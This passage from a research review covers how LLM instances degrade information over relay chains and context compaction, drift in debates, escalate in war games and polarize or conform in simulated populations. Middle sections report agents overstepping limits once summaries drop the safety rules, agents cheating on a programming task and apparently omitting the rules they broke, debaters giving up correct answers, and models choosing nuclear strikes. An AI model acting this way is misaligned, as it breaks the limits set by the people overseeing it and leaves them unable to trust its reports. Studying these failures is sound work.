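If someone ran the lorry story again, the vehicle might well turn into a van, since nothing suggests that Llama prefers buses. Random errors like this make chains from the *same* text end up far apart, whereas a consistent tendency moves chains from *different* texts in the same direction. Researchers can separate the two by running each of several texts many times, then measuring the average change, which reflects the consistent tendency, and the spread between repeats, which reflects the random errors. The fall in toxicity is clearly consistent. The translation scores can't show whether the errors are random or consistent, because they measure how many claims are wrong but not whether the errors lean in any direction.

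Instances can also keep dropping the same kinds of material. Ghafouri and Ferrara started 100 chains from one 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and tracked 26 details over 100 hops. Each instance of Gemini 3 Flash had to pass on "the important parts". On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. People and places tended to last, while supporting evidence and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. Asking the final instance to write for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

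The same researchers also varied how certain or emotional the starting texts were. These differences shrank over the chain as the texts moved toward moderate confidence and muted emotion, so tentative reports became firmer and emphatic ones milder. The view that chains settle on the model's own leanings predicts this convergence. A process that magnified small leanings without limit would not pull both kinds of text toward the middle.

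### How losses compound

A small loss at each hop can compound into a large one over a long chain. If each hop preserves 98% of the facts that reach it, the expected share left after n hops is 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% after 20 hops. If each hop preserves 95%, the expected share after 20 hops is 36%.

The calculation assumes that every surviving fact faces the same risk at every hop. Often, though, some facts are easier to lose than others, so those go first and the losses slow down. The library story kept 34% of its 26 details after 100 hops. At a steady rate of loss, about 21 would have remained after 20 hops. Instead, most of the loss happened in the first 20 hops, and the number then levelled off at around nine.

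A capable model with clear instructions may lose almost nothing after the first hop. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed work briefs containing twelve facts through six instances and told each one to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still had at least 97.3% of the facts at the end in all five message formats. In most formats, almost all the loss came from converting the original brief into the format. With plain prose and an instruction to convey every fact exactly, the model lost nothing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 61% to 82% of the facts, depending on the format.

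Zeng contrasts this with an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, since those stages had to transform the content and the instances in the relay only had to copy it. Instructions can thus make a chain look more reliable than the model would be without them, so *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a telephone game without the usual request for accuracy.

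Instances can also recover lost facts if they have another source of information. A pure relay provides none, but an agent working on a task may rediscover what its predecessor no longer had.

### Editing a document again and again

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested something closer to office work. They collected real documents, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, from 52 fields and asked models to make pairs of edits that should cancel out. A model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the documents passed from one instance to the next. The researchers counted any difference from the original after both edits as damage.

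After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. Python code was the only field where most models did the job almost perfectly. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score was down to 58.7 after 100 edits and still falling, though more slowly. Giving models tools for reading files and running code made the results slightly worse, at least with the simple software Laban and colleagues used. All these models date from early 2026 or earlier, and scores within the GPT family had been rising fast.

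The simple calculation can be far off. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after the first pair of edits. If every later pair had done the same proportional damage, it would have scored 56 after 20 edits and about 5 after 100. Its actual score after 20 edits was 71.5. A short test can also mislead about which model is better. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

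The damage was also very uneven. Most pairs of edits left a document nearly intact, but a few lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large failures caused about 80% of the total loss. After 20 edits, at least one had occurred in 55% of GPT-5.4's runs. When facts disappear together like this, the average may still be right, but it no longer describes a typical document, because many are in good condition and some are badly damaged.

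Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions, because a document with a wrong figure still looks complete, while one with a missing section may not.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent on a long job eventually fills its context. The software then asks the model to summarise the work so far, clears the context, and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. Afterwards the agent is in the same position as a fresh instance that has received a handover note, so each compaction is effectively a hop. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that in widely used coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, each new summary builds on the previous one.

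Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much learning is lost when agents relay what they know through short notes. Agents played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out for themselves. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each in a chain. Each agent in the chain left the next a 300-character note, which was long enough to state all the rules of a game. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, learned less in the chain. By the eighth round, a chain had typically learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

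Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, it did about as well as an agent that had played them all, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. When notes were still limited to 300 characters but their writers could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the games where they had lost most. Most of the loss therefore came from basing each note on the last one. Asking for better notes hardly helped. A rule that takes several rounds to work out depends on observations whose importance isn't clear at first, and writers leave those observations out.

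Facts missing from one note can return in a later one, so a chain whose members keep learning can lose facts at every hop without losing all of them. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If those were the only changes and the rates stayed constant, the share of correct facts would settle at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The measured share levelled off at 50%.

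### What survives best

Names, central events and whatever the next instance needs for the task last longest, while doubts, sources and prohibitions are lost much more easily. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress real instruction files for agents to half their length. It kept 83% of the step-by-step procedures but only 53% of the safety rules. After five rounds, 10% of the safety rules were left.

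*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in coding sessions with real users. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal from its half-finished files, but the files don't show that the user put a folder off limits.

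Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Part of this rise may be due to a change in which models were being counted. The GPT models summarised often, so they probably dominate the later figures, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Task scores mostly did not fall, so an operator watching only the scores would not have noticed that the rules were missing.

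*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out. On the programming task, however, agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the omission, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

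Doubt is also easily lost when one agent passes a message to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can pass on a polished answer without the uncertainty behind it, so the next agent has no reason to check it. Ghafouri and Ferrara found the same problem in human readers, who rated texts from the end of a chain as more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

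Errors persist in relayed messages about as often as facts do. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through relays by the small model. Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the true name remained in chains without the swap. The swap did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. But none of them depended on that name, and a wrong deadline or a missing condition could do more harm because later decisions build on it.

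Relays can therefore make agents more dangerous without making their messages more extreme. A plan's wording may become calmer and more polite with each relay while the plan loses the warning that it needs someone's permission. The remedies are fairly simple. Zerhoudi and colleagues copied safety rules word for word instead of summarising them, and 96% were still intact after five rounds. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context, so that whoever writes the next summary can work from it instead of the last summary.

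## Whether debates and simulated conflicts harden positions

If repeated exchange makes instances more extreme, debates and war games are natural places to look for it, because they give instances opposite sides to defend or territory to fight over. A debater may harden by moving further from the middle on the topic, or by becoming surer that it is winning while its position stays the same. In a war game, an instance's moves may become more hostile. Researchers have measured all three changes, and they don't happen together.

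### Twenty turns of debate

Ko and Geiping took their 20 topics from the website ProCon.org, ranging from school uniforms and Pokémon GO to the death penalty. Besides debates between copies of the same model, they ran debates between different models in 17 pairings. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all weaker than today's best models.

The debates began in much the same way but gradually moved to end regions characteristic of each model, with or without assigned sides. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates three times with different random choices, the repeats ended in similar places.

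The end regions are broad, though, and overlap. On a standard clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the final messages by model gave 0.07, and grouping by topic gave −0.03. Every model scored above 1 on Ko and Geiping's own separation measure, but that measure can't fall below 1. For three of the eight models, messages on different topics were closer together at the end than at the start, and for the other five they were further apart. Copies of a model seem to converge more on a manner of debating than on a particular message. A judge model scored Claude Haiku nearly three times as high as any other model for commenting on the conversation, and found that copies of Grok rebutted each other most.

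To track positions, Ko and Geiping had each debater rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn, with the whole conversation in its context. When neither copy had a side to defend, Grok's ratings levelled off on the supportive side and Claude Haiku's levelled off below the midpoint.

When different models debated from opposite sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward the middle in both roles, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. GPT debaters assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes ended up more supportive of it. Each debater's system prompt told it at every turn that it "intrinsically" believed in its side, but for most of these models the conversation gradually outweighed that instruction. This is evidence against the view that instructions decide where a chain goes. However, the ratings are self-reports, and a model that has just agreed with its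 partner may answer the questionnaire to match.

The partner also affected where a model ended up. The distance between two different models' last messages was on average 24% smaller when they talked to each other than when each talked to a copy of itself. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but no smaller for Grok and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

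### Arguments that turn into agreement

Agreement rose much more clearly than extremity did. The judge model scored how much each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 for outright rejection to 1 for full endorsement. The average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. The share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%, and the tone became more positive.

In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began by acknowledging each other's points and ended by trading near-identical compliments. Social filler rose from under 2% of what GPT-4o mini wrote at the start of the debates to about half by the last turns. In another debate, Claude Haiku asked whether it and Gemini had properly tested their consensus on banning phones in schools, but Gemini just agreed again, praising the question as a critical insight.

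Expressions of doubt also became rarer, and the hedging score fell from 0.39 to 0.10. Much of this drop may come from the change of subject rather than growing certainty, since a thank-you needs no hedging. A separate score for how firmly a message commits to its claims fell in four of the six models for which Ko and Geiping give figures. It rose most in Nemotron, an open model whose copies also agreed with each other more than most. Two copies debating violent video games ended up repeating emphatic slogans word for word. Certainty and agreement can therefore grow together, and measuring only the distance between two debaters would not show this.

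### Debaters who both expect to win

A debater can also become more confident of winning without changing its view of the topic. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups, using six policy motions and ten models from early 2025 or before. Each side gave three speeches, and after each of its own speeches a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100.

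| Opponent | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech | Debates where both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| A copy, with both bets visible | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

The debates between copies are the most informative because two copies can't each have a 75% chance of beating the other, whereas a model facing a different opponent might have good reason to think itself stronger. Stating the odds removed the initial overconfidence and reduced the later rise in confidence.

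The timing of the bets does not explain the rise. Each model bet just after its own speech and before reading the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had seen one more speech from its own side. This could inflate the first bet, when the model had seen one of its own speeches and none of its opponent's. By the last bet it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's, so the extra speech should have mattered less.

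The experiment can't show that the opponent's speeches caused the rise, because none of the four set-ups had a debater give three speeches with no opponent. Restating their own case may by itself make debaters more confident, much as it made the students studied by Brauer and colleagues more extreme. Overconfidence is also common among people. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though the students' estimates varied far more than the models' did.

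### Why the average belief may not move

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether debate brings instances closer to it. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate on average moves instances neither closer to the right answer nor further from it.

In this model, an agent's belief is a tally of votes for the possible answers. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tally. All the agents answer at once, then each reads every answer, including its own, and adds one vote for each to its tally.

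Suppose five copies each start with three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each copy then has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five answers are right. Adding these to each copy's tally makes it six to four, which is still 60%.

A single debate can raise or lower belief in the right answer. In 34% of debates, four or five of the answers are right, and the belief rises to 70% or 80%. In 9%, at most one answer is right, and the belief falls to 40% or 30%. The average over all debates stays at 60%. A process whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

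The result therefore applies to the average over many debates, and positions can still harden in a single debate. After ten rounds, each tally holds 55 votes. If the belief then stands at 60%, the next five answers can move it by at most five percentage points, so early results tend to last. An operator who runs one debate sees the agents settle firmly on an answer, but much of that firmness may come from chance in the early rounds.

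The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. This nearly assumes the result, because belief in the right answer would rise if the arguments for it were more persuasive than the arguments against it. The second is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical copies that all see one another's answers, but it can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours.

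Choi and colleagues compared the theory with debates between five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on seven tests. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average debater's accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less on four tests and fell by between four and nine points on the other three. They describe the pattern as essentially flat, which understates the fall on the formal logic test, from 49% to 40%. That test has only 126 questions, so chance may account for part of the fall.

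A larger change may come before the first of these measurements. A copy of Qwen working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right. After reading the other answers once, the average debater got 54%, and accuracy then stayed close to 50%. The 81% and 54% figures come from separate runs, but the gap between them is too large to fit a theory in which the expected belief never changes. The gap was smaller on school mathematics and almost absent on the other five tests.

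Copies of Qwen did better when they voted without debating first. Across the seven tests, one copy averaged 72%, five copies that debated for two rounds and then voted averaged 74%, and five that voted straight away averaged 77%. With GPT-4, Choi and colleagues found almost no difference between debating and voting.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting makes the model's favoured answer more likely to be chosen, which helps when that answer is correct. If each of five copies has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right 68% of the time, but at 40% it will be right only 32% of the time. Copies share many of their errors, so on some questions most of them will start out wrong for the same reason.

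Debate can then make the answers worse. In the tally model, an agent that reads three wrong answers and two right ones moves toward the wrong answer, and it would move toward the right one if the numbers were reversed. Real debates appear to work similarly. Choi and colleagues cite Estornell and Liu (2024), who found that debating models often converge on the majority's answer even when it is a common misconception. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who observed agents giving up correct answers for wrong ones during debates.

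Conformity is nevertheless useful when the majority is usually right. In one variation, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority had to keep it. In another, each agent copied the majority answer with 30% probability. After five rounds, these rules raised accuracy across the seven tests from 71% to 75% and 76%. They helped by keeping later rounds of debate from overturning correct majorities, but they would preserve incorrect majorities equally well.

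A third variation let an agent keep its answer only once it was correct, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Accuracy rose to 83%. Part of this gain comes from giving each agent several attempts, but the result also suggests that debaters often reach the right answer and then abandon it. Agreement among copies at the end of a debate is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

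### Eight copies as rival states

Instances in a debate only exchange text, but in the war game in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), they could also act on each other. Eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a copy could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 kinds of action ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the copies read the summary before choosing their next actions.

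The researchers scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A country's *escalation score* for a day is the sum of its points, so one nuclear strike outweighs 29 acts of de-escalation.

The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The average escalation score for copies of GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Average scores rose for every model, but most of the increases were too small to be statistically significant. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in 7% of its actions.

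The more lasting results come from reruns of the peaceful scenario, each with one feature of the game changed. When the copies of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 couldn't send messages, their average escalation scores didn't change significantly. When the countries had no assigned goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, although its average score didn't clearly change. Some of the original goals conflicted by design, with certain countries wanting to overturn the existing order and others wanting to preserve it. The same countries also tended to be the most violent whichever model governed them, which again suggests that the goals and histories in their prompts influenced how violent they were.

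This evidence favours the scenario over the conversation as the cause, but each condition had only ten simulations, so a moderate effect of messages could have gone unnoticed. Removing the messages also didn't end the exchange, since the copies could still see and answer one another's attacks.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

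The 30 possible actions form an *escalation ladder*, an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only verbal descriptions of them, but each action also has a number, used for analysis. Complete surrender is −95, returning to the starting position is 0, and nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, is 125. Using battlefield nuclear weapons starts at 450, threats of all-out nuclear attack start at 850, and the attack itself is 1,000.

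At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions below 0, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser action, and the game raised it to the maximum. The game did this at random with a small probability to simulate accidents, and only the side whose action was raised knew it was an accident.

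The games between copies of the same model ended differently. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4, and their game ended after seven turns. Two copies of Gemini crossed it on turn 1, and their game ended after nine. Two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Payne suggests that the copies of Claude escalated quickly because each found the other's threats credible. But the copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible and did not escalate, so credibility alone can't explain the escalation.

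One game per model is little basis for saying what copies of a model usually do. The scenarios also differed. Claude's copies played a rising and a declining power, and the prompt included a warning that the opportunity "may not come again", which Claude cited when it decided to press its advantage. GPT-5.2's copies played a crisis over an alliance, and no similar urging to act at once appears in their reasoning. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the scenarios.

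### Scenario or exchange

GPT-5.2's results are the clearest sign that the set-up matters. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. In one game it held back for most of 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before time ran out. A safety test that used only open-ended crises would have made the model look far more restrained than it was under a deadline.

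However, only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. A standoff or a threat to the regime's survival may provoke a harsher response than an alliance dispute even when there is plenty of time. The result shows that changing the scenario can change the behaviour, but not how much of the change is due to the deadline.

How far a game escalates also depends on which models play it, even when the scenario stays the same. In the alliance crisis, the game between Claude and Gemini climbed to 850, the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude to 575, and the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 to only 125.

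It is harder to show that the models provoked each other. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This is consistent with each hostile move provoking another, but it would also happen if both sides were escalating independently. We can't distinguish these explanations without knowing how often opponents de-escalate after milder moves.

The accidents happen at random, so they make one side's move more hostile for reasons unrelated to either side's plans. If opponents respond more harshly after an accident than in similar turns without one, the exchange itself is causing some of the escalation. Another test would pit each model against a scripted opponent that never goes above a fixed level of escalation. A model that still escalated would be responding to its goals and the scenario.

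So far, agreement and confidence in winning rise most reliably in these experiments. Hostile moves rise in some games, and stated positions tend to level off or soften. Different stakes may explain part of this pattern. The debates in which positions softened had no winner, so the debaters lost nothing by agreeing. Confidence rose in debates that had a winner, and in the war games a concession could mean losing territory or the whole game. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and measures, but it is easy to test. Researchers could rerun the debates of Ko and Geiping with the same models and topics, tell the debaters that a judge will pick a winner, and see whether they still drift toward agreement.

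## Whether populations of instances polarize or agree

Two debaters can only move together or apart, but a population of fifty or a thousand instances can also split into camps that agree internally while growing further apart from each other. Researchers look for this kind of split in simulated societies, and their early results conflicted.

Most of these simulations have the same parts. Each agent receives a starting opinion and a *persona*, a short description of an invented person that may include age, education and personality. A network determines which agents can reach one another, and a separate rule selects whose opinions an agent reads in each round, much as a recommendation system does on social media. Each agent also has a memory of earlier rounds, usually in the form of a summary. At the end of each round, the agent states its opinion again, often on a scale from −2 (strongly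 against) to 2 (strongly for).

Copies of a model with the same prompt would mostly begin with the same opinion, so researchers have to introduce the disagreement. The simulations therefore test whether existing disagreement grows or disappears, not whether copies would develop disagreement on their own.

### Measuring polarization and agreement

In this research, "polarization" usually means how spread out opinions are, which is different from the group polarization that psychologists study. The standard measure is the variance,

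P = (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where N is the number of agents, vᵢ is the opinion of agent i and v̄ is the average opinion. Two other measures compare agents with their neighbours in the network. *Disagreement* is half the average squared gap between an agent's opinion and its neighbours' opinions. *Neighbour correlation* is the correlation between each agent's opinion and the average opinion of its neighbours. In an *echo chamber*, agents mostly hear views like their own, so a population full of echo chambers should have high polarization, high neighbour correlation and low disagreement.

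If half the agents are at −2 and half at 2, polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, is 4, the highest possible value on this scale. Neighbour correlation is 1 if agents are linked only within their own camp and close to 0 if the links are random, but polarization is 4 in both cases. If every agent then moves to 2, polarization falls to 0, the same as if every agent were neutral. Researchers therefore need to report the average opinion as well, because variance alone can't detect escalation by consensus.

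### Early simulations

Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, had 100 copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 discuss whether AI should have human rights and whether master's graduates should start a doctorate or find a job. Equal numbers of agents began at each of five stances, and each agent had a reason for its stance. The reasons for the extreme stances were more emotional. In each of ten rounds, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others and then wrote its own again.

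A parameter α controlled how selectively agents listened. For an agent with a positive stance s, the weight on hearing an agent with stance s′ was

1 / (1 + e^(−α(s′ − s)))

An agent at 1 was about 15 times as likely to hear a given agent at 2 as one at −2 when α was 1, but only 3.4 times as likely when α was 0.5. The rule groups like-minded agents together and also favours agents on the same side who are further from zero.

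Under the stronger selection, the English-speaking copies of GPT-4 split into two extreme camps on both questions, though opponents of AI rights outnumbered supporters. Under the weaker selection, they still split over the doctorate, but on AI rights they all converged on the extreme stance "absolutely must not give". Copies of GPT-3.5 mostly converged on a single stance.

*Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies with contrasting results. Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of agents drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, while Piao and colleagues saw polarization emerge in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves.

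In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini for 30 simulated days on three kinds of network. A *small-world* network has tight clusters with short paths between them, a *scale-free* network has a few hubs with many links, and a *random* network has neither tight clusters nor hubs. Each agent read only neighbours whose opinions were within two points of its own. The correlation between neighbours' opinions rose on all three networks, but large blocks of similar opinion formed only on the small-world and scale-free ones.

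These experiments used models that are now old, and critics question whether the behaviour comes from the interaction or only repeats patterns in the training data.

### Rerunning the echo chambers

In May 2026, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, rebuilt the simulation of Wang and colleagues in new software and averaged five runs per condition. They also used GPT-4o-mini, so the main comparison shows whether the result is repeatable, not whether it holds for newer models. Each cell below gives the original change first and the rerun's second.

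| Network | Polarization | Disagreement | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.58 / +0.52 | −0.19 / +0.02 | +0.40 / +0.30 |
| Scale-free | +0.58 / +0.59 | −0.47 / −0.36 | +0.67 / +0.58 |
| Random | +0.94 / +0.46 | +0.16 / +0.05 | +0.49 / +0.35 |

Polarization and neighbour correlation rose on every network in both the original study and the replication, and the scale-free results match closely. But in the replication, disagreement did not fall on the small-world network, and polarization rose only half as much on the random network. The original team's code also gave results that differed from the published ones, so the new software probably did not cause the differences.

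Sarangi and colleagues then changed one part at a time. They let the agents post, repost, reply and like on an imitation of Twitter, and polarization still rose, from 2.13 to 2.99. The prompt reminded each agent of the opinion it had last stated. Without this reminder, polarization reached only 2.70, and when the agents also had a simpler memory, it reached 2.39. The two changes eliminated about 70% of the rise. The reminder may work like the repetition that made students more extreme in the experiments of Brauer and colleagues, since the agent keeps rereading and restating its own view.

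The only newer model in the rerun was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026. Its copies also became more spread out, reaching 2.61 in the set-up where GPT-4o-mini reached 2.99. But their neighbour correlation stayed near zero and disagreement between neighbours rose, so they polarized without sorting into like-minded neighbourhoods. The echo chambers are therefore a repeatable result for GPT-4o-mini in this design, but not a general property of language models. A four-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about how the strongest current models would behave.

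### What tips a population one way or the other

How much a population polarizes depends heavily on which neighbours each instance interacts with. When Sarangi and colleagues replaced similar neighbours with opposing ones on the scale-free network, final polarization fell from 2.72 to 1.80, below its starting level. Choosing neighbours without regard to opinion gave 2.43. The correlation between neighbours' opinions didn't fall in either case, so exposure to opposing views made the population more moderate overall without breaking up its like-minded neighbourhoods.

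Agents that listen mainly to like-minded others don't always stay far apart in their opinions. Jiang and colleagues ran 540 simulations with 50 agents each, using opinions on gun control and abortion from Reddit comments. After every round, each agent linked to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original stance. Some agents were copies of the model Phi-4, and others followed a formula that averaged their neighbours' opinions with their own original stance.

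Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every population. The shape of the starting network made no detectable difference, because the rule replaced all the links after the first round. But on a scale from −1 to 1, polarization ended at 0.30 when all the agents were copies of Phi-4 and at 0.60 when they all followed the formula. The copies of Phi-4 had moved much further from where they started, so much of their apparent agreement came from abandoning their positions. A measure based on the squared distance from their original stances was 13 times as high as for the formula agents, even though every prompt still contained the text that expressed the original stance.

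When a population agrees, the model's own leaning helps determine the position it settles on. Ohagi found that agents discussing the doctorate in English often came to favour it, while those discussing it in Japanese favoured a neutral stance. Ohagi suggests that the models had absorbed a cultural difference from their training data, since doctorates are less common in Japan than in the United States. Nearly all repeats of each condition ended the same way. This consistency fits the view that chains settle on what the model already favours. The AI rights discussions show that the favoured position can be extreme.

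Personas make consensus less likely. Ohagi lists them among the strongest influences on whether agents polarize. In an experiment by Sarangi and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o-mini with detailed personas took a wider range of stances in their posts than copies with less detailed ones, although their vocabulary was no more varied. A persona stays in the prompt every round, so it can keep restoring differences that conversation would otherwise reduce. Agents that share one system prompt and one goal lack this source of difference, so they are more likely to reach consensus.

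### Agreement with nothing to agree about

Agents may converge even when they have no reason to prefer any option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions at random. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again, until each agent had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, according to Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026).

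In groups of 50, copies of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Copies of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the size of the majority. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

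½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small values and levels off at −1 and 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, differs between models. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align with one another.

Suppose 60% of agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent picks that opinion 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. With β = 3, an agent picks it 77% of the time, so the majority grows. For small majorities, β has the same effect as g in the feedback model, because the majority grows only if β is above 1.

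Full agreement requires a stronger force, β. Even after everyone agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e^(−2β) of picking the other option. In a group of N agents, about one dissents at a time when β equals half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues place the threshold for full agreement close to this value.

Agreement also becomes harder in larger groups because, for most models, β falls as the group grows. Together, the two effects limit how large a group of each model's copies can be and still agree reliably. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested. When De Marzo and colleagues split a group of 150 copies of Llama 3 70B each time it failed to agree, the resulting smaller groups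 held together.

The limit generally rose with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. If that trend has continued, the much stronger models of late 2026 should be able to agree in very large groups, but the experiment covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless, and it doesn't show that agents would follow a majority against good reasons. In Öz's article, De Marzo argues that conformity alone can bring a population of individually well-behaved agents to a stable, misaligned state. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, likewise reports that conformity can lead agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. The experiment with arbitrary opinions included no wrong answers or unsafe values, so the debates in which models gave up correct answers to join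 a mistaken majority are more direct evidence of the danger.

### A bias that no single agent has

De Marzo and colleagues' agents could see the whole group, but a convention can also spread when each agent sees only its partner. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment on people that Baronchelli and Damon Centola published in 2015. People were paired, and each proposed a name for the same face and earned a reward if the names matched. They saw their partner's choice but not the rest of the group's. One name spread to everybody when anyone could meet anyone, but when the network limited who met whom, different names could survive in different parts of it.

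In 2025, Ashery, Baronchelli and colleagues put language models in a similar situation, and shared conventions emerged again. They also found that a population could develop a collective bias that its members did not have individually.

A made-up example shows how a population can develop a bias that its agents don't show when tested alone. Agents choose between the names A and B. An agent with no history picks each name half the time, so a test of single agents finds no bias. In every round, each agent then sees the latest choices of two others picked at random. If the two choices match, the agent copies them. If they differ, it picks A 55% of the time.

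When a share p of the agents choose A, the expected share in the next round is

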